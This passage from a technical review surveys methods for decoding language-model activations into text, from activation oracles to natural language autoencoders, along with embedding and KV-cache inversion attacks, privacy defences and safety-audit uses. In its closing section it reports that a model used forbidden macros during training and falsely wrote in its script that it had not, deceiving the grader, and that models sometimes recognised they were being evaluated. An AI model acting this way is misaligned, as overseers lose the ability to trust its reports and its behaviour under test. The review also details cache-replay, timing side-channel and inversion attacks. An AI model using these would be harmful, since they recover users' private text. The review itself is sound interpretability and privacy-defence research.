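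Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target on facts about the invented people. A verbalizer that relied only on the target's activations should have failed, but LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none can have come from the target, which had no information about these people.

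The zeros are less conclusive than they look. In a related experiment with enough examples to train a linear probe, the probe found only about 25% of the attributes, so the activations may not have contained much to read. The verbalizers may also have been unable to name a made-up food even if the activations contained a trace of it.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to this problem by training verbalizers on much more varied data. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to answer any question about activations inserted into its prompt. It learned from about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and prediction of the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

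This last task, which made up about 60% of the data, trains the oracle both to invert activations and to predict future text. But some of the texts came from ordinary web pages that the target model had not written. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can predict the next words of such a page from the words before them without knowing much about what the model has computed. The training may therefore reward the shortcut that makes oracles hard to evaluate.

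The best evidence that oracles can do more comes from an experiment in which researchers trained 20 copies of a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the oracle couldn't have learned which word was secret during its own training, which used activations only from the original model.

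Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the invented-person test, with shuffled but ordinary attributes such as pizza. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the attributes right, compared with about 5% for an untrained model, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. So verbalizers can report some things that the text doesn't contain. However, a secret word or favourite food learned in training stays in the model across prompts, whereas the model would have to form a plan for the next paragraph while reading a particular prompt.

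### Three tasks in which recovered text doesn't help

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on ordinary models without implanted secrets, mostly Qwen3-32B. In three tasks, knowing the words near the activation helped little.

- **Predicting a number.** The model had to solve an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, and the oracle had to say which number was coming. It kept answering "10" or "12", whether the correct answer was −8,369 or 138. The model may not have been able to solve the longer problems in its head, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1.
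- **Detecting flattery.** A hint about the user's preference made the model change its answer to a moral question. From activations during the model's reasoning, the oracle had to tell whether this had happened. It got a ranking score of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, or 0.60 with the model's whole response.
- **Noticing missing information.** Some puzzles lacked a fact needed to solve them, which visibly confused the model. The oracle identified the missing fact in at most one of 54 cases.

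As a control in the missing-information task, Jakkli and colleagues took a neutral phrase that the model had written for a complete puzzle, such as "No, because it's a", and inserted it into the model's reasoning about the incomplete version. The oracle then received activations for exactly the same words in two contexts, one with all the facts and one with some missing. It gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases, so any difference between the activations had almost no effect on its answer.

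In a related experiment, the researchers chose points where the model was about to correct itself and the oracle's output had included the reason for the correction. They edited the earlier reasoning to contain a different mistake but kept the words at the tested position the same. The oracle's output included the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it only repeated a word from just before that position.

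They also found a clear case of the second confound. When they asked about topics that Qwen3 censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle detected the censorship at least as well without any activations as with them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen3, so its own weights already contained the facts. They asked only three questions per topic, but this control is easy to run and any verbalizer study could include it.

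The oracles did better on some tasks. They detected a slight push towards pirate-like speech before it showed in the model's output. They also predicted the next token of the model's reasoning with an F1 score of 38 out of 100, compared with 30 for a language model that read only the words at the tested positions. That comparison favours the oracles, though, because the activations they read could contain information from all the earlier text.

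### Attempts at repair

Bauer and colleagues changed the oracle's training so that recovered text would be less useful. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. With these questions and some smaller changes, the oracle's score on a set of 11 tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. One of the clearer improvements was on a test that, like the splicing experiment, uses the same words from different contexts.

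They also dispute part of the earlier failure. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which gives an accuracy of 50% even if the oracle assigns "Yes" a higher probability when it is the correct answer than when it isn't. On a similar flattery task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but a ranking score of 0.83. This bias may not fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues already reported ranking scores. But if they calculated those scores from plain yes-or-no answers, the same bias would have pulled the scores towards 0.5.

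The oracle's performance also depends on how many activations it gets. When asked to explain why a model was about to correct itself, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary copy of the model that read the full text, but only the oracle had been trained to answer questions of this kind. When Bauer and colleagues trained a model in the same way on the full earlier text instead of the activations, it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result holds, an oracle could still show what a particular activation contains, but it would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the transcript.

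Asking the oracle several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree reduces false answers. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 47% of the time overall and 94% of the time when at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened in about a fifth of cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) also found that agreement among twenty answers was the best guide to whether a freely written answer was correct. Agreement doesn't help rule out the confounds, because a verbalizer that guesses "rabbit" from the recovered word "carrot" will probably do so every time.

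*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses inversion as its method rather than as a baseline. A separate model answers questions using only the recovered text. On questions about passages of up to 64 tokens, the best version for Llama-3.1-8B scored 62 out of 100, compared with 42 for an activation oracle and 49 for the best other verbalizer.

A reader can inspect the recovered text, and the method invents much less than the other verbalizers do. When asked for the patient's name in a medical summary, it gave a false name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for the others. It gave the right name only 3% of the time, so it mostly left the name out. The method is a strong baseline for future-text decoders, but it can find a plan only if the inverter writes it down, because the second model receives only the recovered text.

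### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for a model's plans. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the target model:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of one token's input vector and writes a description *d*, usually four or five short passages.
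2. The reconstructor reads only *d* and tries to produce the original activation. Its output is *r*(*d*).

Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original by reducing

loss = average of ‖*h* − *r*(*d*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

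1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. For three Claude models, the method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the description only has to identify the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. For example, "a children's poem about a carrot" and "the model has decided to end on 'rabbit'" might lead the reconstructor to nearby vectors. The reconstructor is also a language model, so it may work out "rabbit" by itself if the description quotes the poem's first line. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that better reconstruction of activations did not always lead to better reconstruction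 of the model's behaviour.

The descriptions often contain false claims about the input, and these claims are easy to check against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about plans could be even less reliable, and there is no text to check them against.

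The early training is a particular problem for claims about future text. To get readable descriptions, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from the text alone, when asked to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer therefore learned from the start to write about expected continuations. When it reports that a line will probably end in "rabbit", it may be predicting the ending from text it has recovered, much as Opus 4.5 made predictions from the original text.

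Text recovery can't explain everything these verbalizers report. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three models with different secret words read the same text, and the verbalizer gave three different answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most such models from the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. As with the oracles, though, these secrets came from training and were not plans for a particular text.

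### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Because a description in words is easy to edit, researchers can test whether the content it describes affects what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

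They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors. The difference between them, Δ, points from the rabbit version to the mouse version, and the researchers added it to the model's activation at the line break:

new activation = *h* + *α* · ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

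Here *α* sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked in about half of the trials, and some of the other lines were odd or broke off into comments.

Changing a single position in one layer made the edited content appear at the end of a line the model hadn't started. At least some of the description's content about the rabbit therefore corresponds to something that can influence the later word, which decoding alone can't show.

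This result is weaker evidence that the model had planned the line. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the model didn't make a new plan that fit the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may simply have made words like "mouse" more likely wherever they could fit. Using a mouse vector from an unrelated description would help test this. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located its planning.

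The experiment also doesn't show how the verbalizer arrived at the rabbit. The carrot and the rhyme both suggest one, so the verbalizer could have recovered the first line and predicted the rabbit from it, even if the model also had a plan.

A second edit avoids the problem of simply promoting a word, because it mentions no particular number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The researchers conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector could work like a new instruction in the prompt, which would change the answer whether or not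 the original state was a belief. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through its public interface, which makes the result fragile.

So far, reading activations hasn't helped much when the full text is available. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked a strong language model to predict from a transcript whether a given edit to the prompt would change a target model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short program did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's variables. Adding an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (which splits activations into many separate features) did not improve the predictions for either target model. The tools changed some predictions, but made them worse about as often as they made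 them better.

### A test for future-text decoders

The procedure below, inferred from these designs, is one way to test whether a decoder has found a plan. None of these papers runs it in full.

1. Save an activation just before the passage of interest, and let the model write the continuation several times.
2. Recover the input from the same activation with the best available inverter. Let the target model continue the recovered text several times, and score the results against the real continuations. This is the inversion baseline.
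3. Score the future-text decoder in the same way. It should have the same training data and a model of the same size as the inverter, so that it doesn't win just because it is a better decoder.
4. Run the decoder again with no activation and with one from an unrelated text. Anything it still gets right comes from its own knowledge.
5. Count only the decoder's lead over the inversion baseline as possible evidence of a plan.
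6. Change the part of the activation that led to the prediction, and check whether the model's later text changes to match. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.

The inversion baseline should use the target model itself in step 2, including any fine-tuning. Otherwise a secret word would count as a plan just because the model that continues the text wasn't trained on the secret.

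Suppose the task is to predict the last word of a couplet. The table gives three possible outcomes, with invented numbers. The last column shows how often the target model produces the same word again when given the real first line.

| Decoder | Inversion baseline | Target with the real text |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 55% | 40% | 60% |
| 59% | 59% | 60% |

In the first case there is no evidence of a plan, even though the decoder is right far more often than chance. The 15-point lead in the second case could come from the inverter's mistakes. If the inverter writes "Emirates Stadium" where the text had "Pizza Hut Park", a decoder that correctly predicts more about Pizza Hut Park gains a lead from past text alone. One check is to remove every correct prediction that depends on something in the real input but not in the recovered text. A stricter check is to measure how much usable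 information the activation adds beyond the real text.

The third case shows the main weakness of the test. When inversion is nearly perfect, the target model gets almost the original text and can form the same plan again. The decoder then does no better than the target model, even if the decoder read a real plan directly from the activation. Inversion will usually be this accurate when the decoder gets all of a layer's activations, so the test is more informative with a single activation.

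Ma and Rui showed that Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme stored at the line break, but its rhymes would probably still fail in this way. An inverter could recover "fright" from the state at the line break, and Gemma could then work out "night" again from the recovered line.

The intervention in step 6 is therefore worth running even when the decoder shows no lead. It should also cover the words before the predicted one, because by Hanna and Ameisen's definition a plan has to shape those words.

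A model that fails the test may therefore still have a plan. The decoder may also be unable to put what it reads into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report a concept even though it is present in the activation.

No one has compared Pochinkov and colleagues' paragraph decoders with an inversion baseline. The closest comparison is the one Jung and colleagues made with past text in their study of stories.

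## What stored or shared vectors expose, and what defences cost

Researchers can use inversion as a baseline for testing decoders, but it becomes an attack when someone who holds other people's vectors uses it to recover text they don't have. How much the attacker can recover depends on which vectors they have and what else they can do, such as query the model that produced the vectors.

### Who holds vectors without the text

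| Holder | Vectors | Other access that attacks usually assume |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database provider, or a thief | One sentence embedding per passage | Queries to the embedding model, or some texts with their vectors |
| Server that runs part of a model | Activations at every position of one layer | Often the model's weights |
| Outside safety auditor | Activations from chosen layers | Example prompts with their activations |
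| Holder of a leaked cache | Stored attention vectors for every position | The weights, or a way to run the model on the cache |

For vector databases, Elaasar and Lopes assume that the attacker can't see the embedding model's weights but can send it texts and collect the embeddings. Anyone with an account can do this for the commercial models they tested. Most of the compute goes into training. For text-embedding-3-small, the first model took about 13 hours on five GPUs and the corrector took 48, but the attack then works on any vector from that embedding model. ALGEN and vec2vec need less access but recover less of the wording. Elaasar and Lopes also point out that organizations that store only embeddings to minimize the personal data they hold may be storing recoverable text without realizing it.

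Servers that run part of a model are in a stronger position. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) considers systems in which each participant runs some of a model's layers and receives activations from the participant before. Dong and colleagues say that in one such system, Petals, every server has to know all the weights to choose its layers. A dishonest participant would then have everything that SIPIT or token basis selection needs.

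An auditor might receive a model's activations to detect false statements or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Dong and colleagues assume that this auditor does not have the model's weights but can run prompts through the model and save the resulting activations, which is enough to train an inverter. If the auditor gets only last-token states, the much lower recovery rates of Rep2Text are a better guide to the risk. Sharing activations from fewer positions is a simple way to limit what an auditor could recover, if the audit works without the other positions.

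At each position and layer, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value. The program stores them in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered the prompt from the cache of a single layer. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) demonstrates three attacks. One uses the model's weights to calculate the input from the cache, and another doesn't need this reverse calculation. The third adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and lets the model continue, so the attacker doesn't need an inverter.

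Part of a cache can reveal text from outside that part. In a small test in *KV-Repurpose* (2026), the researchers computed caches from prompts that contained a name and a separate passage, then kept only the section for the passage. A model that used these sections to answer questions produced the correct name in at least one of three attempts for 35 of 100 names. Attention had presumably carried the names into the vectors for the passage. The researchers now compute reusable caches from the passage alone.

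Users of a service can sometimes learn about each other's prompts through a shared cache, even without access to its contents. A faster response may show that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, which lets an attacker test guesses. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this but slows the service. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8% to 39% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

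### Laboratory results and real incidents

These recovery rates come from laboratory tests. Dong and colleagues used public datasets and did not attack a real service, though they reported their findings to OpenAI, Meta and the Qwen team. Other researchers recovered leaked passwords and real emails, but from vectors they had computed themselves.

No confirmed case of a criminal inverting stolen vectors seems to be public. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an attacker can invert a copy of the vectors without leaving a trace on the victim's systems.

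Ordinary data leaks are easier to document. Many vector databases keep each passage next to its vector, so a thief can read the text directly. In 2024 the security company Legit Security found about 30 vector databases open to anyone on the internet. Their contents included private emails and customer details. Inversion adds to the harm mainly when the owner has encrypted the text or stores it elsewhere.

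### Noise stops exact recovery but not every attack

The simplest defence is to add a random number to each entry of an embedding:

noisy vector = *v* + *σ* · *z*

Here *z* contains independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. For a vector with 768 entries, the noise has a length of about *σ* · √768, or 0.28 when *σ* is 0.01. An embedding of length 1 then has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to its noisy version. In the Nabo Gass example, a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.99 still had the wrong date of birth, so this much noise hides the differences that vec2text relies on.

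Search still works because it compares each vector with a query, and only the part of the noise in the query's direction affects the result. At *σ* = 0.01, that part changes a similarity score by about 0.01, which matters only when two documents have nearly equal scores. Seputis and colleagues confirmed the original finding that noise of this strength stops vec2text with little harm to search, but warn that the strength needs careful tuning.

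The same argument explains why a different attack survives. ZSinvert, the method that uses an ordinary language model to write candidate texts, only has to find out which candidate is closest to the target. A little noise rarely changes the answer. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, the paper that introduced the method, measured its token F1 on noisy embeddings of 32-token web passages:

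| Embedding model | *σ* = 0.001 | *σ* = 0.01 | *σ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 62 | 60 | 30 |
| GTE | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| GTE-Qwen | 53 | 54 | 38 |
| GTR-base | 52 | 54 | 32 |

The strongest noise roughly halves the attack's scores but also makes the embeddings useless for search. Weaker noise barely lowers the scores, though the attack was never good at recovering exact wording. Noise at 0.01 can therefore protect a password or a date of birth much better than the subject of an email.

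Attackers can also learn to remove noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) consider a service that adds noise to every embedding it returns, including those of the attacker's guesses. The difference between the target and a guess then contains noise from both, with a combined length of about 0.39, which interferes with vec2text's corrector. Their attack first trains a network to remove noise from the vectors, without any clean examples. This requires the noise level *σ*, which an attacker can estimate to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times. The cleaned vectors gave BLEU scores about 2.5 times as high as vec2text got from the noisy ones.

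*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another defence, in which the user multiplies all vectors by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number and the original vectors have length 1, an attacker can undo this by dividing each vector by its length.

### What differential privacy would require

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about noise. In its strict local form, for any two texts *x* and *x*′ and any set *O* of possible noisy vectors,

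P(noisy vector of *x* is in *O*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(noisy vector of *x*′ is in *O*)

When *ε* is small, the noisy vector provides little evidence about which text produced it. This requires a lot of noise, so researchers working on embeddings often use a weaker version, in which the exponent is *ε* times the distance between the two original vectors. This version only requires texts with similar vectors to be hard to tell apart.

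Even the weaker version requires a lot of noise. A standard way to achieve it is to add noise *z* drawn with a probability density proportional to exp(−*ε*‖*z*‖). In *n* dimensions, this noise has an average length of *n*/*ε*. With 768 dimensions and *ε* = 1, the noise would be 768 times as long as the embedding. Reducing it to 0.28, the level at which search still works, requires an *ε* of about 2,700. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, so the guarantee would then allow a noisy vector to be up to *e*^1,200 times as likely under one text as under the other. This guarantee gives no meaningful protection, so any practical benefit has to come from the weakness of the attacks.

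Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, try to use the noise more efficiently. The data owner lists what to protect, such as names or diagnoses. The method compares sentences containing these words with copies that lack them, learns which entries of the vector differ, and puts most of the noise there. In tests on six datasets, the resulting embeddings leaked less and stayed more useful than those protected by two existing forms of differential privacy.

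The formal guarantee is weak for the entries that get little noise. Under the paper's bound, a difference in those entries can count up to 1,000 times as much in the exponent. The owner also has to anticipate everything that could reveal the secret. If the list includes "diabetes" but not "insulin", the vector may still reveal the diagnosis.

### Rounding stored embeddings

Seputis and colleagues tested a less demanding defence, which stores each entry of the embedding in 8 bits. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks its first ten results, and leakage with vec2text's BLEU score.

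| Dataset | Search quality, before → after | BLEU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 → 0.281 | 59.1 → 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 → 0.206 | 38.5 → 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 → 0.245 | 63.1 → 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 → 0.844 | 35.9 → 27.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 → 0.256 | 56.6 → 24.2 |

A second rounding method gave almost the same results. Rounding seems to make the vectors only slightly less useful, and unlike noise it needs no tuning. However, Seputis and colleagues used an inverter trained on unrounded vectors, and they warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train a new one.

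Inversion will probably still work on vectors rounded to 8 bits. Rounding moves a vector of length 1 with 768 entries by at most about 0.11, well below the 0.28 for noise. The rounded vector still has 6,144 bits, so the counting bound allows about 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Because rounding is repeatable, unlike random noise, an attacker can also round the vectors of their own guesses in the same way, and the correct text will still match the target exactly.

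### Protecting activations inside a running model

Activations are harder to protect than embeddings because the model's remaining layers have to compute with the activations themselves, whereas search needs only the approximate distances between embeddings.

Dong and colleagues tested four defences on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using their trained inverter and prompts about mental health. They measured how much usefulness the model lost with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

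| Defence | Setting | MMLU | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | F1 of 88.8 |
| Quantization of the model | 8 bits | 65% | F1 of 88.8 |
| Quantization of the model | 4 bits | 62% | F1 of 88.6 |
| Dropout | 70% or more of entries set to zero | about 25% | similarity above 70 |
| Noise on input vectors | *σ* = 0.01 | below 40% | almost unaffected |
| Noise on input vectors | *σ* = 0.05 or 0.1 | about 25% | fails |
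| Differential privacy | *ε* = 5,000 | slightly lower | almost unaffected |

Quantization here means rounding the model's weights, so these results don't contradict those for rounded embeddings. Dropout sets random entries of the activation to zero and scales up the rest. In another of the paper's tests, reconstructions with a similarity of around 70 had a token F1 of only about 30 to 43, so dropout did damage the attack considerably, but by then the model could no longer answer the exam questions.

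The defence in the last row limits the activations' entries to between −200 and 200, then adds noise directly to them. As with embeddings, an *ε* of 5,000 guarantees almost no privacy. When *ε* was much lower, the model stopped working before the attack failed.

Even at the weakest level tested, the same noise defeated token basis selection, the attack that uses the model's weights, because noise prevents a close match with the leaked activations. The trained inverter can tolerate small errors because it only has to recognize patterns that usually accompany certain words. If Dong and colleagues had tested only the attack with more access, differential privacy would have appeared to work.

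Training the model's first layers to hide the prompt may work better than adding noise afterwards. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) trains activations to have as little mutual information with the prompt as possible while remaining useful for the task. It reports that this reduces attack success by up to 35% compared with existing defences, which is still far from complete protection.

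Dong and colleagues recommend protecting the whole computation instead. Some processors and GPUs can run a model in an isolated area that the server's operator can't read. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would also hide the activations, but it is still too slow for large language models.

### Filters that remove the wording and keep the task

Eguard, a defence from *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), passes each finished embedding through a second network. This network is trained to make the embedding reveal less about the text while keeping it useful for a chosen task. The stated aim is to lower the mutual information between the embedding and the text, but the paper's main formula, as printed, would raise it.

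The table shows results for one embedding model on a task that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The attacker trained GPT-2 to write out the text.

| Defence | Attack's token F1 | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 94.3% |
| Adversarial training (FreeLB) | 39.8 | 84.4% |
| Adversarial training (FGSM) | 14.2 | 82.7% |
| Differential privacy (DPForward) | 9.4 | 60.7% |
| Differential privacy (Sanitization) | 6.8 | 54.6% |
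| Eguard | 4.8 | 93.8% |

With either form of differential privacy, the vectors do little better than random guessing on this task. Eguard protects the wording better than both and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The words the attacker still recovered were mostly common ones such as "the" and "is". Eguard also worked against attackers who trained on filtered vectors, who reached an F1 of about 6, and against attackers who trained a network to reverse the filter.

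Eguard's protection and accuracy both fell on an embedding model it wasn't trained on. The tests also left out attacks that check their guesses, although this checking produces most of vec2text's exact matches. An attacker with access to Eguard could pass each guess through the embedding model and then Eguard, and compare the result with the target. As long as Eguard gives different texts different vectors, the attacker can still recognize the right text, so Eguard only makes the information harder to use.

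Even a defence that hid the wording perfectly would leave some information exposed. Anyone with the task's classifier and a vector protected by Eguard can tell whether the sentence was positive. If a clinic trained a filter to keep diagnoses so that it could sort its records, the filtered vectors would reveal the diagnoses. Ordinary search has the same problem, because an attacker who can embed "the patient has diabetes" can look for the nearest stored vectors without inverting any of them.

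Results from weak inversion attacks support this. Huang and colleagues could identify diseases from clinical notes that they could hardly reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues' attack on Enron emails had a token F1 of only 22 for one embedding model, yet GPT-4 classified 92% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original. Revealing "something" is a low bar, but one reconstruction kept the place name St. Lucie and the news that a picture was making money.

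### The legal and security status of vectors

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information is personal data if it relates to a person whom someone could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whoever assesses this must consider cost, time and available technology. A better inversion attack could therefore turn a stored vector into personal data without any change to the vector.

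European guidance has dealt mainly with models, not with the vectors they compute. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract that data from the model, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant. The Board expects developers to test this against current attacks, including reconstruction. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to call an embedding anonymous just because it contains no readable words, but the Board didn't decide that question.

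In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice added that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it, since a recipient may have no reasonable way to identify the people it relates to. The case concerned comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. A database provider could try to use this argument for embeddings, but it would be weak if the provider could query the embedding model cheaply and the stored passages contained names.

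Security guidance addresses embeddings more directly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry lists inversion as a risk, along with unauthorized access, leaks between customers who share a database, and poisoned data. Its recommendations are mostly ordinary security measures, such as strict access permissions, separation of users' data, and logs of what each search retrieves. Zhang and colleagues advise companies to treat a leak of embeddings as a leak of the documents. OWASP's entry covers search systems, so it has little specific guidance for an auditor who receives activations or a company that stores caches.

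## Protective and harmful uses of activation decoders

An inversion attack recovers what a user wrote. A verbalizer can also reveal what the model has inferred from that text, including information about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions from their natural language autoencoders reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contains clues to them. The descriptions also sometimes quote whole sentences from the conversation. A developer who uses the tool to find out what a model is about to do will therefore also learn about the user.

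### Traits that the user never stated

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, where the model answered in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five such conversations they studied, each with a different answer language, the descriptions named that language well before the answer began and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

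This pattern made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They later found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with an answer in the original language, which would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The tool's descriptions helped the developer trace the fault, but they also amounted to a guess about a person's native language, based on weak clues and possibly wrong.

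Some safety questions can't be answered without reading such guesses. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research organisation Transluce lists several of these questions, including whether a model treats users differently once it has inferred something about their identity. To check this for occupation, an investigator has to know which occupation the model inferred. The investigator could often use invented users instead of reading real people's conversations.

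### Who gains what

How useful a decoder is depends mostly on whether the person using it already has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full conversation would do well on all the tests they used to measure their verbalizers' progress, so someone with the text could learn a user's likely occupation by asking an ordinary chatbot. A decoder offers that person convenience and perhaps evidence of the model's plan, while someone who has only the vectors gains the private text.

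| Who | Already has | What a decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Text, model and activations | A quicker way to look for plans and hidden inferences |
| Auditor with transcripts | Text and activations | The same, without relying on the developer's account |
| Auditor without transcripts | Activations | Users' text and traits |
| Cloud host running the whole model | Text and model, if it can read the machine's memory | Little |
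| Cloud host running some layers | Activations, often the weights | Users' text and traits |
| Thief with stored activations | Activations | Users' text and traits |

A cloud host that runs the whole model already has the prompt in memory, while one that runs only the middle layers must first recover it by inverting the activations. If this works, the second host can run the model on the recovered prompt and read any other layer, so a verbalizer adds little.

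Recovering the exact text from a single activation is hard, but a thief with a few scattered activations may be able to do harm with just a description of the topic and the user. The thief doesn't need the conversation to run a verbalizer, because the verbalizer accepts any vector of the right size. Staff at Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, showed this by accident. They gave a verbalizer vectors from a sparse autoencoder instead of a conversation, and it sometimes produced passable descriptions of them, according to Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

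Activations can also contain information that doesn't appear in the transcript. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms, and the model infers a likely diagnosis but writes only that the patient should see a specialist. Someone who steals the activations might learn the diagnosis, even though the doctor never saw it. The evidence so far suggests that such unwritten content is more likely to be a word, a topic or a judgement than a finished draft.

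Hidden text that the model has already written is much more exposed. If a service hides the reasoning a model has written, or a filter blocks an answer after the model has produced it, every token of that text has its own activation. For an attacker it is past text, so full-state inversion could recover most of it word for word.

### What Anthropic has used verbalizers for

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small reusable pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading the grader, but the model never mentioned this in its written output.

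The audits also looked for signs that a model recognised it was being tested, since it might then behave better than in real use. The researchers read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never said it suspected an evaluation in the second test. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

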